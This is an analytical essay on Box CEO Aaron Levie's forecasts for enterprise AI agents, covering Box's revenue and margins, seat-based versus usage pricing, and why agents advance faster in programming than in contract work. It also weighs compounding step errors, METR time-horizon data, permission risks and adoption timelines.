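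Box's results are good but modest. In the quarter it reported on 1 December, revenue grew 11%, up from 9% growth a year earlier, and net income rose from $12.1 million to $30.5 million. Signed contracts that Box has yet to count as revenue grew 15%, to $1.7 billion, which suggests that revenue growth could pick up further. Dylan Smith, the chief financial officer, said growth had accelerated for six quarters in a row, excluding changes in exchange rates (EconoTimes, *Box Sets Annual Earnings And Revenue Outlook Above Estimates After Q3 Beat*, 2026).

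Levie told Wheatley that the growth "was all driven by enterprise AI". That overstates AI's role, because some customers were also replacing old file servers or needed Box's security certifications, though AI may have persuaded them to act sooner.

Demand for seats at Box has not fallen so far. Its net retention rate, which compares what existing customers pay now with what the same customers paid a year earlier, rose from 103% to 106% in the year to July 2026. Box attributed this to higher prices per seat and to customers buying more seats. The extra seats are the stronger evidence of demand, because higher prices can offset a loss of users. A customer that pays 30% more per seat could drop 23% of its seats and still pay about the same in total.

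This supports Levie's claim that agents and seats can grow together, but it is much weaker support for the idea that agents' use will bring in large sums. Suppose activity on Box rises ninefold in three years, as in the second row of the table above, and revenue keeps growing by 11% a year. Revenue would rise by about 37% over that period, and Box would earn roughly 85% less per action. That might still be a good business if each action costs little to serve.

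Other vendors' results in 2026 suggest that heavy AI use can be expensive to supply. SaaStr reports that the design company Figma's gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) fell by about five percentage points in a year because of AI costs, partly from trial products that brought in no revenue. Canva, another design company, cut its growth forecast by a third, partly because its controls on usage couldn't keep up with demand. Box's gross margin fell by only 0.2 points, to 81.2%.

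When other companies' agents read documents in Box, those companies pay for the computing, but Box pays for the AI its own agents use. SaaStr's explanation that Box doesn't pay for the AI therefore applies only to outside agents. Levie told analysts that price cuts by OpenAI and Google can improve Box's margin, which they could do only if Box buys their models. Box expects its gross margin to slip to about 80% in the quarter ending in January, partly because more customers are using its AI.

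When SaaStr compared Box with Snowflake in August, Snowflake, which charges by consumption, had a net retention rate of 126% in its latest quarter. Its existing customers were increasing their spending much faster than Box's. Snowflake sells data processing and charged this way long before agents were common, so the gap can't be credited to agents, but it shows how much faster revenue can grow when customers are billed by usage.

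Salesforce is closer to the typical seat-based company that investors were worried about. It said in August that annualised revenue from Agentforce, its product for building agents, had risen 240%, according to EconoTimes. This growth is strong evidence that customers will pay for agents from an established vendor, but it doesn't show whether they are keeping their seats. Levie told Platformer that Box, a Salesforce customer, would end 2026 with more salespeople, and so more Salesforce seats, than it had at the start. He could also imagine 10 to 100 more uses for agents on Salesforce than he could have two years earlier. But Box's sales are growing, and a customer with a shrinking sales team would be a harder test.

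## Why agents spread faster in programming than in other office work

Levie expects agents to do most of the clicking in business software within about three years, but he expects offices to change much more slowly, with programming as the exception. In June 2026, he said in CXOTalk's *Why Enterprise AI Agents Lag Outside Engineering* that engineers had taken up agents very quickly, while other office workers were only starting. He gave three reasons: programmers are technical, they can test code, and their agents can see all the code for a project.

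### A codebase and a contract

A programmer can install a new model when it comes out and fix the setup when it breaks. The work is mostly text, and AI models have learned from large amounts of public code. After an agent changes a program, the programmer can run a regression test, which checks that what worked before still works. A programmer on a project can usually open all of its code, so the agent can too.

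A supplier's new contract meets none of these conditions well. The lawyer handling it may know a lot about liability but not how to connect an agent to the company's purchasing records. If the agent misses last year's agreement with the same supplier, a programmer might suspect a broken connection, but the lawyer may see only a confidently worded summary.

There is also no test for a good contract. Levie points out that a contract has to survive the other side's edits, and perhaps a court case. Software can check that the dates agree and that a required clause is present, but a badly worded termination clause can go unnoticed for years until someone tries to end the contract. The lawyer therefore has to read the agent's work closely, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

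An agent working on a supplier contract needs the supplier's earlier contracts, the negotiators' emails and the price the finance department agreed to. These may be in three systems with three owners. A lawyer who couldn't open one of them would message a colleague, but Levie said in The a16z Show's *AI Inside the Enterprise* (2026) that an agent with the same permissions will get stuck because it doesn't know whom to ask.

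Testing is probably the hardest of the three conditions to reproduce outside programming. A company can hire technical staff and grant permissions, but it can't run a test that shows whether a contract is wise.

### Small errors over many steps

Testing matters because errors compound over a long task. If errors are independent and nobody checks the work, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes all n steps correctly with probability p^n.

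| Success on each step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

An agent that is right 98% of the time on each step would therefore get about a third of its twenty-step contract reviews wrong. Suppose the same agent does a twenty-step programming task, with a test after each step that catches every failure. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same 98% chance of success, each step fails only 0.04% of the time and the whole task succeeds about 99% of the time. This estimate is too high, because real tests miss bugs and an agent that fails once is more likely to fail again. But it shows how the same model could be useful for programming and still be too unreliable for legal work.

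The 67% figure for contracts may be too low, since errors often cluster. If the agent fails mainly on contracts with unusual wording, a larger share of its reviews will be entirely correct. The lawyer would still need a way to tell which contracts are unusual.

In July 2024, Levie forecast that by mid-2027 the error rate on customers' questions would fall from 5% to 0.1% and the cost of a task from $2 to 10 cents. If the same error rates applied to each step of a twenty-step process, its success rate would rise from 36% to 98%. By Levie's standard, 98% is still too low for a regulated industry, so people would have to keep checking the results.

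The nearest public measure of progress comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

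A 50% success rate is far below what an insurer or a law firm needs. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of work, a model with a 27-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of about 23 minutes. At METR's doubling rate, though, that limit would reach eight hours in about 16 months. On the same assumptions, the error rate on a short task of fixed length would fall fiftyfold in about 20 months. Levie's three years therefore looks cautious for work with checkable answers, but it may not be for customers' questions, where the right answer can depend on an unwritten policy.

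The cost forecast is harder to judge. In *Aaron Levie, Box CEO* (2026), a transcript of his June 2026 CXOTalk interview, Levie said that AI was getting more expensive to use because investors had stopped subsidising it. The forecast could still be right, since the price of a 2024 task can fall while companies spend more on newer models and longer tasks. A fair test would compare prices over time for the same task at the same quality. Levie expects companies to use the best models for planning and review and cheaper ones for most of the work.

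### Which draft, and who may open it

An agent can do every step correctly and still fail if it starts from an old draft instead of the signed contract. "An AI problem is really a data problem," Levie said in Big Technology's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic's Direct Faceoff + Future of Agents*. He thinks a company starting from scratch would write down every final decision where agents could find it. Established companies keep their authoritative documents in many places and often maintain them badly.

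Giving the agent access to everything creates a different risk. Many companies have relied on what Levie calls "security through obscurity". An employee may have permission to open a salary file without ever learning that it exists, but an agent that searches the whole system will find it.

Permissions get even harder when a team shares its work with agents. Levie argued about this with Steven Sinofsky, a board partner at a16z and former Microsoft executive, and Martin Casado, a general partner there, on the firm's podcast in April 2026. Pember's *An infinite pool of software engineers* describes Levie as "clearly bullish" and the other two as "more cautiously skeptical", but Levie was the cautious one on permissions.

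Casado would treat an agent like a new employee, with its own accounts, because companies already have ways of controlling what employees can see. He had given his personal agent its own Gmail account and credit card. Levie replied that this works for one person but wouldn't work in a team of 50. A colleague might share a confidential acquisition file with a lawyer's agent when the lawyer isn't allowed to see it. The lawyer is responsible for the agent's mistakes and so needs to inspect its work, but doing so would reveal the file. Levie also thought an agent would be ten times easier than a person to trick into telling an outsider what it had read.

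Casado answered that companies already cope with careless and corrupt employees, and that agents may end up about as reliable as people. Levie didn't rule that out, and Box is preparing for agents with their own accounts. But he said nobody yet knew how to give an agent fully secure access to the confidential files for a merger. Levie's argument is stronger for 2026, because the threat of dismissal restrains most employees but has no effect on an agent.

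Agents can also interfere with each other's work. Levie imagined 5,000 employees, each with an agent, sharing a set of folders. One agent might move a file while a second was editing it and a third was trying to delete it. Programmers have long used version control, which records every change and flags the ones that conflict. Most departments have nothing as strict for their contracts and marketing plans.

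### Old systems and redesigned work

Sinofsky's main objection is about old software. He told The a16z Show that any company that has 1,000 people or is more than ten years old is a mass of systems that still need to be connected, and that AI doesn't help with this. Earlier that month Levie had suggested that agents could connect systems whenever an employee's question required it. Sinofsky said finance and IT chiefs feared that employees would break their systems of record this way. He expected companies to let agents read data for several years before letting them change much of it.

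Levie largely accepts that the old systems have to be modernised first. He thinks this will give decades of work to consulting firms such as Accenture and Deloitte, which are helping OpenAI bring agents into large companies. Sinofsky thinks products like SAP, which runs companies' finances and supply chains, will stay because their knowledge is spread through their screens and internal rules as well as their databases. Levie instead thinks companies will eventually replace most software that agents can't use, though a few of these large systems may last the longest.

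Sinofsky also doubts that most employees can tell an agent what to do. He said most people would fail if asked to draw a flow chart of a task they do at work, and that in a marketing team of 50, perhaps one person could draw one for the whole plan. Levie answered that people would learn, as they have with earlier tools. He gave the example of a marketer at Anthropic who had used the company's coding agent to automate work that might have taken five or ten people. The others objected that marketing is easy when demand is almost unlimited, and Levie agreed that he needed a better example.

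By June Levie had a more practical answer, which was that companies would place technical staff inside each department to study how it works, move its data into modern systems and change the process so that an agent can take part. In Box's *Aaron Levie and Rao Surapaneni of Google on governance security*, Surapaneni similarly says that companies can use AI to improve their existing processes but may have to redesign many of them over time. Redesign is slow because it changes who approves what, and the people who currently approve things must agree to the change.

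Sinofsky is more optimistic about the tools. He recalled that a cousin began her career supervising a room of interns who made spreadsheets, and a couple of years later she was making them herself. He expects setting up a group of agents to become ordinary just as quickly. That would weaken the first of Levie's three reasons, because office workers would no longer need a programmer's skills to do this.

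Casado blames management for many of the failures. In his account, a board demands more AI, the chief executive hires a consultant, and the company ends up with a central project that nobody understands. Because so many employees plainly use ChatGPT well, he dismissed a widely quoted MIT figure that 95% of large companies' AI efforts fail. In *Software finally eats services*, Levie, Sinofsky and colleagues (2025) had already contrasted successful personal tools with struggling official pilots. Casado is right that project failures understate how much people use AI, but an employee drafting emails with ChatGPT is very different from an insurer using agents to process claims.

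Usage figures can also overstate how much useful work agents do. Casado had spoken to an employee of a large company that rewarded staff for using AI. The employee and some colleagues were giving their agents useless tasks to raise their usage totals.

### How much faster programming has become

Even in programming, the gains are smaller than the speed of the agents suggests. Casado said code written with AI tends to get worse over time, so a company may add as many problems as it solves. His criticism is more credible because he works closely with many AI coding companies and is enthusiastic about them. Levie replied that Box still relies on code and security reviews, and put its gain at two to three times, not five to ten. AI had built 80% to 90% of one new feature, but a full security review then delayed its release.

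Two months later Levie told CXOTalk that Box might be able to do three, five or ten times as much as before, and that agents could shrink a one-year project to two months. Better models may explain part of the change. But in the same interview he estimated that engineers spend 60% to 80% of their time on necessary routine work, such as updating old components and testing unusual cases. If agents do that part ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 2.2 to 3.6 times faster. Even if the routine work took no time, the project would go only 2.5 to 5 times faster, less than the sixfold gain in Levie's example. The April figure is therefore easier to believe, unless agents also speed up planning and review. Contract work has a similar limit, because drafting faster doesn't make the other side reply sooner.

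The cost of computing also slows the spread of agents. Levie said in April that estimates of how much of its engineering budget a company should spend on AI computing ranged from 1% to 100%. Public technology companies spend 14% to 30% of revenue on research and development, so the higher figure could wipe out their profits. Sinofsky compared the worry to early fears about cloud computing and expected it to pass. Levie agreed that it would within ten years, but finance chiefs have to set next year's budget. By June he was warning that a badly written prompt without proper limits could cost $50,000 overnight.

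An engineering manager can judge whether the money spent on agents produced working software. Levie would accept an engineer running ten experiments at once and throwing nine away, because one may succeed. A legal department that ran ten agents on the same contract would have to pay a lawyer to decide which answer was best.

### Whether it will take a decade

In early 2025, Levie gave The Cognitive Revolution an estimate of at least a decade. In June 2026 he said "years and years", although AI had improved enormously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give independent support to his reasoning. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks, which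 is close to Levie's distinction between code and contracts.

The European survey that found a 4% productivity gain from AI also fits a slow start, though it covers AI in general rather than agents. METR's results fit Levie's argument less well, because models are improving on tasks that are hard to score as well as on those with checkable answers. Progress on contracts may therefore be only some way behind progress on code.

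Fast progress can also delay adoption. Levie told The a16z Show that many IT chiefs were stuck choosing between two or three designs for their agents, because the AI laboratories kept overtaking each other and a wrong choice would be expensive. He advises companies to retry a failed project after six months. At METR's doubling rate, the length of task a model can handle roughly triples in that time, so the advice is sensible, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to wait.

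Better models should remove some of the obstacles Levie describes sooner than others. If an agent can set up its own connections, the user needs less technical skill, and a second agent can catch some of the first one's mistakes. But neither agent can decide who may see a merger file or persuade a department to give up its approval process, so a timetable of many years for resolving those issues at large, regulated companies still looks reasonable.

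New companies are the strongest reason to doubt the ten-year estimate. Levie thinks a law firm or marketing agency started today could arrange its files and permissions for agents from the first day, and could disrupt older rivals until they caught up. He expects such companies to meet the usual corporate problems as they grow. But if they take enough clients first, agents could be doing much of an industry's work before its established firms have finished reorganising.
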